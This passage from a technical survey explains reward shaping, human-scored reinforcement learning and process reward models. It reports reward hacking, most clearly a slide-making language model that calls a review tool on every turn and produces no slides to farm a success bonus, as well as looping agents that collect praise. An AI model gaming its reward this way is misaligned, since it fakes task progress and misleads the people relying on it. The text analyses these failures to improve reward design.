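Another approach removes the penalty for finishing. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone changed the task so that, for the agent, it never ended. When the agent reached the goal, it moved straight to the starting cell and could keep collecting scores. Researchers call this a continuing task, as opposed to an episodic one, which consists of separate attempts.

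In a continuing version of the corridor, an agent that always goes right gets +1 at every step forever, so its return is $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100, compared with 24.6 for pacing. No policy can do better than always going right, because +1 is the highest possible score.

Changing the task from episodic to continuing also makes it harmless for a trainer to score everything generously. If the trainer adds 1 to every score in a continuing task, the return of every policy rises by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episodic task, the extra point favours the policies that take longest to finish.

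Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment with the continuing task and 20 to 23 trainers per discount factor. Agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and those at $\gamma = 0.99$ fully succeeded most often. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of people training a far-sighted agent with live scores. Praise was no longer associated with failure, and at discount factors of 0.9 and below, the more successful agents had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment.

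The continuing task works in the corridor because the route to the goal earns more per step than pacing does, but it doesn't make every set of scores safe. If a trainer praised some loop as often as progress, a far-sighted agent would have no reason to prefer the goal.

### What a short-sighted agent doesn't learn

Agents with $\gamma = 0$ can learn only which actions the trainer approves of, not what those actions are for. This is a reason to consider other discount factors, even if agents with $\gamma = 0$ succeed in both versions of the task. Agents with $\gamma = 0$ are easier to build, because predicting the next score is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

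Suppose the corridor trainer gave +1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best return from cells 1, 2 and 3 would be 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the agent could learn to go right. At $\gamma = 0$, left and right would have the same value in cells 1 and 2, so the trainer would have to teach the correct action in each cell and start again if the correct action changed.

Knox and Stone tested this with agents that people had successfully trained on the continuing task. In the first test, they started each agent from each of ten cells away from the best route, some of which it might never have visited. Agents with higher discount factors found the goal within 100 steps more often. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of the 19 agents found it from all ten cells. Some of this advantage may have come from differences in how much the agents had explored these cells during training.

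The researchers then put an obstacle on the best route, two cells from the goal, so that the agent had to find another way.

| Discount factor | Trained agents that still reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

The length of the route helps explain the difference between $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. A score for the last of 19 steps keeps about 83% of its weight at the starting cell if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 15% if $\gamma = 0.9$.

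Even at $\gamma = 0.99$, about half the agents failed this test. A high discount factor lets an agent learn about the goal from the scores only if the scores contain that information. Some trainers said they had rewarded the robot for moving as they would have moved and punished it otherwise. Such scores describe a route, and even an agent with a high discount factor can't infer the route's purpose from them.

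### When planning stays close to the agent

Unlike most agents, those in the continuing experiment could quickly find the behaviour with the highest return, because the program updated every state in the grid many times between actions. A larger task has too many states to update this way. Many common algorithms, including Q-learning, mainly update the values of states near the agent's current position.

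Knox and Stone built a version of the program that planned by simulating 40-step sequences from the agent's current state, so it updated nearby states more often than distant ones. On the continuing task at $\gamma = 0.99$, agents using the original program took an average of 93 steps to reach the goal for the first time, while agents with local planning took 272. Far fewer of the agents with local planning reached the goal ten times before training ended.

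The researchers think positive scores were again responsible. Every state's value started at zero. Because most scores were positive, each update tended to raise the value of a state near the agent, while distant states stayed at zero. The agent therefore preferred the area it already knew, spent more time there and kept updating the same states. It also received no scores for the steps near the goal, because the trainer could score those steps only after the agent took them.

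The program with local planning also made far fewer updates, a median of 589 per step compared with 4,800 for the other program. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the result, because four times as many updates would have extended the exhaustive part of its search by less than one step. Their explanation also fits the values the two programs calculated from the same training records. With local planning, states far from the agent's path often still had a value of zero.

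One possible remedy is to give every state a high starting value, so that the agent is drawn to unfamiliar states. If the value is too high, the agent will explore almost everything, including actions the trainer has already punished, and the trainer might conclude that it isn't learning. Knox and Stone suggest that a modest starting value, close to the average score, might work, but they didn't test it.

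Agents with local planning succeeded about as often in the continuing version of the task as in the episodic one. After finding the best route, 4 of 11 agents got worse in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version, but with so few agents this difference could be chance.

Another experiment added a black pit that sent the robot back to the start and was closer to the start than the goal was. The original program again did much better when the task was continuing. But in the episodic version, agents with local planning did better than agents that updated every state. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. An agent that gets better at maximising its scores can therefore get worse at the task if the scores reward the wrong behaviour.

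They also reran the 19 Mountain Car models with a continuing task, using the same algorithm, which also favours nearby states. Performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at $\gamma = 0.99$, but it was still poor above 0.9. The best average came at $\gamma = 0.7$. It was about eight steps faster than at $\gamma = 0$, but the difference was not statistically significant.

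In 2014, Knox and Stone advised using a low discount factor in practical applications, where local updates are hard to avoid. For research, they recommended high discount factors and continuing tasks, because they expected the largest future gains to come from agents that learn what the trainer is trying to achieve. Their evidence comes from two small tasks, and they cautioned that different instructions, keys or algorithms might change the results.

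### A bicycle and a soccer player

Positive circuits can also appear without human scores. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An extra reward that had seemed reasonable led the agent to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

A reward for progress can easily have this effect if there is no matching penalty for moving away. An agent on a circular path spends about half of each lap getting closer to the goal. If it earns a point for every metre of approach and loses nothing for moving away, each lap increases its total reward. The corridor trainer made a milder version of the same mistake.

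The other well-known case is a soccer-playing agent that was rewarded for touching the ball, to encourage possession. It learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as it could. A continuing task wouldn't necessarily have solved this, since rapid touches can earn more reward per second than playing well. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such failures to extra rewards that don't come from a potential function. A potential function assigns a number to each state, and changes in that number serve as the extra reward.

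In both cases, programmers wrote the reward rules beforehand and a computer applied them, so no human scored any steps. The cases show that a positive circuit can arise without a generous trainer, but they provide no evidence about how people give scores.

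## Adding human scores to a reward that already exists

Many tasks already have a reward, but it gives the agent little guidance. A chess program, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) describe such a reward as poor in information but flawless, because it defines the task, and human scores as rich in information but flawed. An agent that uses both could learn quickly from the scores and still learn to do the task properly.

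The simplest way to combine human scores with an existing reward is to add them together, as Thomaz and Breazeal did in Sophie's kitchen. The agent then maximises the sum, but the policy that does so may not be the best one for the task.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng and colleagues identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$ and adds a shaping reward $F$ to the task's reward whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

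$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an attempt that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two terms with $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens at every later state, so this is a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain.

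The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, because it is already in state $s_0$ when it chooses what to do. If the other term is zero, shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $Q'$ is the action value with shaping. The state value also falls by $\Phi(s)$, so each action's advantage is unchanged. This holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

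The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if the attempt never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the attempt ends, the term remains and can depend on where and when the agent finished. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and an agent can leave a room by one door for a task reward of 5 or by another for a reward of 4. If the potential is 0 at the first door and 2 at the second, the second door is worth 6 and the agent chooses it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, point out that setting the potential of every final state to zero removes the term. Giving all final states some other shared value would also work at $\gamma = 1$, but with $\gamma$ below 1 it would reward or penalise finishing early.

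### The corridor with a prize at the goal

In the corridor, a suitable potential is the negative of the distance to the goal. It is −3, −2 and −1 in cells 1, 2 and 3, and 0 at the goal, as the theorem requires. At $\gamma = 1$, the shaping reward is +1 for a step forward, −1 for a step back and 0 for a bump into the wall, so it adds up to 0 over any loop.

No potential could produce both of the trainer's scores, +1 and −0.5, at $\gamma = 1$. The potential would have to be 1 higher in cell 3 than in cell 2 to match her praise, but only 0.5 higher to match her punishment.

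Suppose the task's own reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent in cell 3 then has the following returns.

| Behaviour from cell 3 | Task reward alone | With the trainer's scores added | With the potential-based reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal at once | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Make one round trip, then enter | 9.80 | 11.27 | 10.80 |
| Pace forever | 0 | 24.6 | 1 |

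The trainer's scores reverse the ranking, but the potential-based rewards preserve it because they add exactly 1 to each return. Raw human scores usually contain positive circuits like this one, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

Scores without the guarantee can still be harmless. If the task's own reward is −1 per step instead and $\gamma = 1$, a round trip loses 2 in task reward and gains only 0.5 from the trainer's scores, so the agent goes straight to the goal. Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential form is necessary, in the sense that any other extra reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

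A potential-based reward can change how fast the agent finds the best policy, but not which policy is best. The ideal potential is the optimal state value. In the corridor with −1 per step and $\gamma = 1$, this is minus the distance to the goal. After shaping, the agent gets 0 for a step forward, −1 for a bump and −2 for a step back, so even an agent that considers only the next reward would act correctly.

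A designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of them can also help. In one grid, moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so Ng and colleagues estimated the steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before finishing. They estimated the steps needed for the whole task, then used the number of flags collected to work out what fraction of those steps remained. A trainer could supply this kind of knowledge by rating situations, but in most of the experiments so far, people scored actions.

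### Potentials for actions

A potential defined only on states can lose advice about actions. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues give an example in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. An expert wants to encourage the same action in two states, so they give both states a potential of 1. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward at $\gamma = 1$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the agent gets no encouragement to take it.

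In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but shaping now lowers the value of each action by its potential, $\Phi(s,a)$, so the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. For example, if two actions are worth 5 and 4 in the task and have potentials of 3 and 0, their values after shaping are 2 and 4. Without the correction, the agent would pick the worse action.

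This method accepts advice about actions, but the adviser has to express it as a potential. A trainer who presses +1 for a good move is giving the reward she wants the agent to receive, so someone has to find a potential whose changes produce that reward.

### Learning a potential from advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the agent could learn this potential by itself. While it learns the task, it also learns a second set of action values, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. If $h(s,a)$ is the advice, these values settle where

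$$\Phi(s,a) = -h(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$$

Rearranging gives $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = h(s,a)$, so the shaping reward matches the advice (on average, when the next state depends on chance). The researchers concluded that if every $\Phi$ starts at zero, the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions and keeps the original optimal policy.

One test used a 20-by-20 grid with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. A program gave advice of +1 for every move right or down. An agent that simply added this advice to its reward got worse over time as it discovered a loop of moves that earned net positive reward. An agent that learned a potential from the same advice reached the goal and learned faster than one without advice.

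They also tried the method on the task of balancing a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was a small reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. By the end of training, agents with a learned potential balanced the pole for 9,982 steps on average, compared with 9,511 for agents that added the advice directly and 5,115 for agents without advice. Each kind of agent used the discount factor that worked best for it. Direct addition worked fairly well here because the goal is to continue for as long as possible, so a positive circuit can even help.

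However, the two properties Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed are hard to reconcile. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice, adding it has the same effect as adding the advice itself, and arbitrary advice can change the best policy. Before $\Phi$ settles, the shaping reward differs from the advice, which may be why the agent avoided the circuit on the grid.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. The shaping reward lowers an action's value by the current potential, $\Phi_t(s,a)$, but the original proof subtracted the initial potential, $\Phi_0(s,a)$. The two are equal only for the first action of training, so initializing every potential to zero doesn't remove the need for a correction later.

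They showed that this matters in practice using a two-by-two grid and a deliberately bad adviser, a program that gave +1 for moving away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even when they explored more, but agents that added $\Phi_t$ back before choosing an action found it.

But the corrected agents given good advice learned more slowly than agents given none. Positive advice makes $\Phi$ negative, and increasingly so as learning continues. The agent's action values reflect the earlier, less negative potentials, while the correction uses the latest one. The correction therefore takes away more than the shaping reward added, and discourages the actions that the adviser recommended.

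### Keeping advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, PIES, leaves the task's reward alone. The agent learns its usual action values $Q$ from that reward and a separate set of values $W$ from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \xi\, W(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of attempts. After that, the advice no longer influences the agent's choices. Since $Q$ never included the advice, the agent can continue to learn the task as usual.

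PIES found the best route in the small grid with both good and bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than an agent without advice on the larger grid and the pole-balancing task. Its guarantee is weaker in that the advice can steer the agent badly until $\xi$ reaches zero. Behboudian and colleagues chose how long to keep the advice based on its quality. In the small grid, they removed bad advice after 5 attempts and good advice after 50, but a designer often won't know beforehand how good a trainer is.

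PIES may also have a weakness with human scores, which its tests didn't include. $W$ adds up the advice the agent can expect in future, so if a trainer's scores contain a positive circuit, they could attract the agent to it early in training. Using only the score predicted for the next action would avoid this.

### Eight ways to use a trainer's scores

Knox and Stone had tested that option in 2010, when they compared eight ways to combine human scores with a coded reward. Their task was Mountain Car, with a reward of −1 per step. They took score models from two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on it, choosing one model that had performed about average and the best of the group. The trainers were no longer involved, so the models' predictions $\hat{h}(s,a)$ stayed fixed.

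The agents learned with a version of SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best available one. Each agent made 500 attempts, and the researchers ran each combination at least 30 times. The table compares the total reward over all attempts with that of the same algorithm without human scores.

| How the agent uses the predicted score | Result |
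|---|---|
| Adds it to the reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Uses it to define a potential for each state | Little effect |
| Receives it as an extra input | Worse |
| Starts with action values copied from it | No consistent gain |
| Adds it to the action values, both for choosing and for learning | Better if initial estimates were low |
| Has an extra action, "do what the score model recommends" | Better with the best model, much worse with the average one |
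| Adds it to the action values only when choosing, with a fading weight | Best |
| Lets the score model choose some actions, with a fading probability | Second best |

The best method is action biasing, in which the agent picks the action with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + w\,\hat{h}(s,a)$. The weight $w$ falls by 2% after each attempt, so about half of it remains after 34 attempts and 13% after 100. The second-best method is control sharing, in which the score model chooses every action in the first attempt and its probability of choosing falls by 2% per attempt. Either $Q$ or the score model chooses each action alone, so a strong preference in $Q$ can't outweigh a weak one in the score model, as it can in action biasing. Like these two methods, policy shaping influences only the agent's choices. It treats scores as evidence about which action is right.

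Knox and Stone noticed that the most successful methods pushed the agent gently towards the trainer's choices and gradually removed that influence. But adding scores to the reward did worse than action biasing even with the same 2% decay, so the decay alone can't explain the difference.

A likely reason is that scores added to the reward become part of the agent's action values. The agent has to unlearn them as the weight on the scores shrinks, and until then it may repeat loops of actions that earn praise. With action biasing, the scores affect which actions the agent tries, but it evaluates those actions by the task's own reward. Action biasing also fits TAMER's assumption that scores already account for later consequences.

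Still, adding scores to the reward was the only method that consistently improved performance over the last 100 attempts when every action value started at zero. Zero is an optimistic estimate in a task where each step gives a reward of −1, so an action's value can only fall once the agent tries it. Pushing the agent towards good actions therefore makes them look worse than the bad actions it hasn't tried. Knox and Stone fixed this by starting all values at about −120, roughly the return of a good policy.

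The potential-based method had little effect even though it was closest to having a guarantee. Its potential was the highest predicted score in each state. In the corridor, that score is +1 in every cell, so the potential doesn't indicate which cell is closer to the goal. Knox and Stone concluded that trainers' scores mostly indicate which action is better in a state, and contain little information about which state is better. They added that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which ignores information about which state is better. They tested only this potential, so the result doesn't rule out better ones.

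The comparison covers only one task and two trainers' models. The researchers also tried four to six settings for each method that needed one and reported the best, so the gains might be smaller on a new task.

### When the task's reward is wrong

Preserving the best policy is useful only if the existing reward describes the task correctly. If it doesn't, adding a potential-based reward preserves the mistake. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method designed for this case, in which human feedback is meant to change which policy is best.

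Training alternates with feedback. After 10,000 or 20,000 steps, the program shows the user the ten attempts that score highest under the current reward. The user marks any segment that contains unwanted behaviour and can explain the problem by pointing to a feature of the state, a sequence of actions or a simple rule. If the complaint is about changing lanes, for example, the program randomises the unrelated features to create 10,000 variations of the marked segment.

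A neural network $R_s$ then learns to predict how many times the user has marked a given kind of segment. In the next round of training, the agent's reward is

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, R_s\bigl[(s_{t-l},a_{t-l}),\dots,(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

Here $R_{\text{env}}$ is the original reward, $l$ sets how far back the segment reaches, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the user's feedback. Gajcin and colleagues describe the second term as a penalty. Since $R_s$ predicts a count, it needs a negative sign, or the formula would reward the behaviour the user marked. At $\lambda = 0.1$, marking a behaviour in three rounds should reduce its reward by about 0.3 per step. If the penalty is too weak, the user can strengthen it by marking the same behaviour again.

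The researchers tested ITERS with three rewards that each left out a cost. They ran 30 rounds of training for the inventory task and 50 for the others.

| Task | What the reward left out | Segments the simulated user marked | Best $\lambda$ | Average number marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to a goal on a 5-by-5 grid | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Driving on a highway | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123 |
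| Managing a shop's stock | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 4.3 |

On the grid, each step forward reduced the reward by 1 and turning had no penalty, so the original agent turned on the spot and never reached the goal. With the best $\lambda$, the agents on the grid and in the shop performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. The highway agents changed lanes about as rarely as agents trained on the correct reward. The highway task needed far more feedback because an agent can weave between lanes in many different ways.

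The results depended on $\lambda$. On the grid, agents didn't reach that level within 50 rounds at $\lambda = 0.01$ or 0.05. They learned more slowly at $\lambda = 0.2$ than at 0.1, perhaps because the penalty was large enough to discourage good behaviour too. Gajcin and colleagues tried several values by hand and judged the results against agents trained on the correct reward. A user who needs ITERS doesn't have that reward, so would have to choose $\lambda$ by watching the agent.

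A program supplied all the feedback, marking segments by an exact rule and giving correct explanations. The tests show that ITERS can correct a reward when the feedback is accurate and consistent, but not whether people would notice the unwanted behaviour, mark it consistently or give useful explanations.

### Step rewards for a slide-making agent

Designers sometimes claim the guarantee for rewards that don't meet its conditions. In Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, a language model learns to make business presentations with 14 tools, for tasks such as searching the web, creating a slide or reviewing the deck. No person scores the steps. A program rates the whole deck after each action, combining fixed rules with ratings from another language model, and the step reward is

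$$r_{\text{step}} = (Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + r_{\text{action}}$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the deck, from 0 to 1, not an action value. The extra term $r_{\text{action}}$ is +0.01 for a successful action, −0.02 for a failed one and +0.1 for successfully finishing the deck. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam state that this is potential-based shaping with quality as the potential, and that it therefore preserves the optimal policy.

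The change in quality has no discount factor, so it matches the theorem's formula only at $\gamma = 1$. At a lower discount factor, it favours early improvements over a better final deck. Suppose one agent raises quality from 0 to 0.6 in its first step, another raises it from 0 to 0.7 in its tenth, and neither changes its deck after that. At $\gamma = 0.9$, their discounted rewards are 0.6 and 0.27, although the second agent's deck is better.

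The formula also has no separate task reward for the shaping to preserve. At $\gamma = 1$, the changes in quality add up to the final quality minus the initial quality, so all of the incentive to make a good deck comes from the final potential. The theorem requires that potential to be zero. If it were zero, the changes would add up to the same total for every deck, and the agent would have no reason to make a good one.

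Both problems disappear if the task reward is the deck's final quality, given once at the end, and $\gamma = 1$. Adding potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero to this reward gives exactly $Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}$ at every step, including the last. Then the claim is correct for the changes in quality, and the shaping preserves the policy that gets the highest automatic rating.

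The bonus for successful actions still breaks the guarantee, because its total grows with the number of actions. Seven unnecessary but successful actions earn 0.07, which equals the difference in average quality between decks from the trained model (0.724) and from Claude Opus 4.6 (0.794), the best model in the comparison. An agent could therefore earn more by making a slightly worse deck and using up its remaining turns.

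After 1,000 steps of a longer training run, the model used the deck-review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The tool always reported success, so the model collected a reward of $35 \times 0.01 = 0.35$ for a deck with a quality of zero.

This wasn't the optimal policy even with the bonus, since a deck of average quality would have earned more than 0.7. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe it as a local optimum, because useful tools can fail and lose reward while reviewing carries no risk. They also blame the training method, which compared only two attempts at a time and had no penalty for moving far from the original model. Even a correct guarantee might not have prevented the collapse, because the theorem is about which policy is best, not which one the agent learns. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest that tools which only provide information should carry a penalty, or earn less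 each time the agent uses them.

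## Human step labels for language-model reasoning

A program scored the slide-making agent's steps. People were the first to score the steps in written solutions to mathematics problems, and models later took over most of that work. Text is easier to score than a moving robot because the lines stay on the page and an annotator can mark a specific one.

### Marking the first mistake

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution, written one step per line. They marked the first major mistake in the model's solution, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution.

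The researchers then labelled every step before the marked one correct, and the marked step and everything after it incorrect. Each label therefore describes the solution up to that step. If the mistake is in step 3, step 4 counts as incorrect even if its arithmetic is right.

The budget was small, so the researchers chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had people label the steps of three solutions to each. Only 21 of 91 candidate labelers passed the qualification test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who agreed too rarely with the others. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

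On these training solutions, two annotators picked the same first mistake 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915. Both figures are slightly too high because the researchers had used the same solutions to remove unreliable annotators.

Annotators also judged whether the reasoning was sound in solutions with the right final answer. They agreed 87% of the time, but most of these solutions were sound, so even careless annotators would often agree. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues suggest that flaws in these solutions are subtler than the clear mistakes usually found in solutions with a wrong answer.

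### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels on MATH, a harder set of problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, gives each step one of three labels.

| Label | What the instructions required |
|---|---|
| Positive | The step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it makes progress towards the solution |
| Neutral | The step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress |
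| Negative | Anything else |

The neutral label also covered doubtful cases, such as a valid but poor suggestion, which let the researchers decide later whether to count these as good or bad. Labellers knew the right final answer but didn't see a reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one method.

For the first 5% of the data, labellers chose among several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. For the remaining 95%, labellers judged complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This saved time and simplified the comparison with outcome labels. For a correct solution, step and outcome labels contain the same information, and for an incorrect one, the step labels add only the location of the first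 mistake.

A score model learns little from a solution with an obvious error, so the researchers looked for what they called convincing wrong-answer solutions, which the latest process reward model (PRM) had rated highly despite their wrong final answers. The PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds.

The PRM800K training set contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Only 14% of the solutions are correct, but 73% of the steps are, because most solutions start well. Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before joining the main phase, which included more test questions, hidden among the regular work.

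### Choosing a solution and training the policy

A process reward model (PRM) can improve a language model's answers through selection or training. In selection, the language model writes many solutions, the PRM scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Training uses the PRM's scores to update the language model, which can then learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates.

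Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM only by having it choose among solutions. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, it chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained only on whether final answers are right, and better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

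However, the two models had learned from different solutions, and the ORM had about ten times as many. To compare the kinds of label fairly, the researchers trained smaller models on identical solutions, using step labels from their large PRM because human labels would have cost too much. The models trained on step labels again did better. In a similar test, choosing convincing wrong answers to label made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Both results therefore depend on the large PRM's imitation of human labels.

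Uesato and colleagues tested both selection and training. Their starting policy had learned from human-written solutions. During training with the PRM, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each line, and the PRM picked the best. The policy then learned to imitate the finished solutions. Each line counted as a separate attempt, so the scores of later lines didn't affect its value, as in TAMER.

| Method | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
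|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no reward model | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Selection with the ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Selection with the PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Training and selection with the ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Training and selection with the PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Annotators judged the reasoning in 200 solutions per method. If one annotator's objection were enough to count a solution as faulty, the last two figures would be about 7%, and if both had to object, they would be close to zero. The small differences between the ORM and the PRM therefore mean little.

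Training had a clearer effect when the policy wrote only one solution per problem. The share of wrong final answers fell from 41.1% to 34.4% with PRM training and to 31.2% with ORM training.

The ORM's predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues think it was easier for the model to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer itself. They caution that this may be particular to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a good result. The PRM started from the ORM's parameters, so it had learned from outcomes as well as from people's step labels.

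### Correct, or likely to succeed

Researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that predict whether a step is correct and for models that predict how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that point. This likelihood is the state value if the only reward is 1 for a right answer and $\gamma = 1$. The two targets can differ widely.

In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, the language model had to simplify $\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ$, and it succeeded in about one attempt in a thousand. One successful solution begins by observing that 100° isn't a special angle, so the solution will need trigonometric identities. This is true but barely helps, so the chance of success after this line is probably still close to 0.1%.

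In a problem from Uesato and colleagues, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculates six a day, but then writes "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies six by two. This gives 12, which is the right answer, so the solution only needs to repeat it.

| Line | Is it correct? | Chance of success from here |
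|---|---|---|
| "100 degrees is not a special angle" | Yes | About 0.1% |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 12 masks | No | Close to 100% |

The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution, while the correctness of a line does not. A stronger model might solve the trigonometry problem half the time, which would raise the score of the same first line from 0.001 to 0.5.

Human labels, too, measure more than correctness. Uesato's annotators could mark a true statement as a mistake if it led to a dead end, and PRM800K's labellers gave positive labels only to steps that made progress. But a low chance of success doesn't necessarily mean a dead end, where success is impossible without going back. The problem may just be hard.

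### Turning step scores into one number

To choose between solutions, a program needs one score for each. It gets that score from an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the step scores. For example, the rule would combine the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 from a four-step solution into a single score.

| Rule | Score for the solution | Score after another line with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 4.1 |
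| Mean | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum favours long solutions whenever scores are positive, as in the corridor. The mean removes that advantage but can hide a fatal mistake. If 19 lines score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the mean is still 0.86. The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring line, so one unfair score can give a good solution a low overall score.

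If each score is the probability that a line is correct given that all earlier lines are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But the product penalises length, since ten lines scored 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. Lightman and colleagues used the product and acknowledged this slight bias. The choice between the product and the minimum mattered little for their process reward model, which scored 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum when neutral steps counted as positive.

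The method of combining step scores matters more if the scores estimate the chance of success. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, because success becomes more likely with each step, and a wrong solution has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The wrong solution ranks higher by the product of its scores (0.22 to 0.06) and by the minimum (0.3 to 0.2). The correct solution ranks higher by the last score (1 to 0.3), which already takes the earlier steps into account.

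*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in tests at Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team. The last step's score worked best for models trained to predict success, while the product and the minimum of the step scores worked better for models trained on judgements of correctness.

### Labels without people

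Labelling steps by hand takes time and skill, because an annotator has to follow every line of a solution she might not have been able to write. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human labels as accurate but expensive and limited in scale. Many developers therefore turned to labels a program could produce from final answers.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, a language model finishes the solution eight times from that point, and a program checks the eight answers. This kind of estimate from repeated random trials is called Monte Carlo estimation. If $a_j$ is the answer from attempt $j$, $a^*$ is the right answer and $N$ is the number of attempts, the soft label is the share that succeed:

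$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

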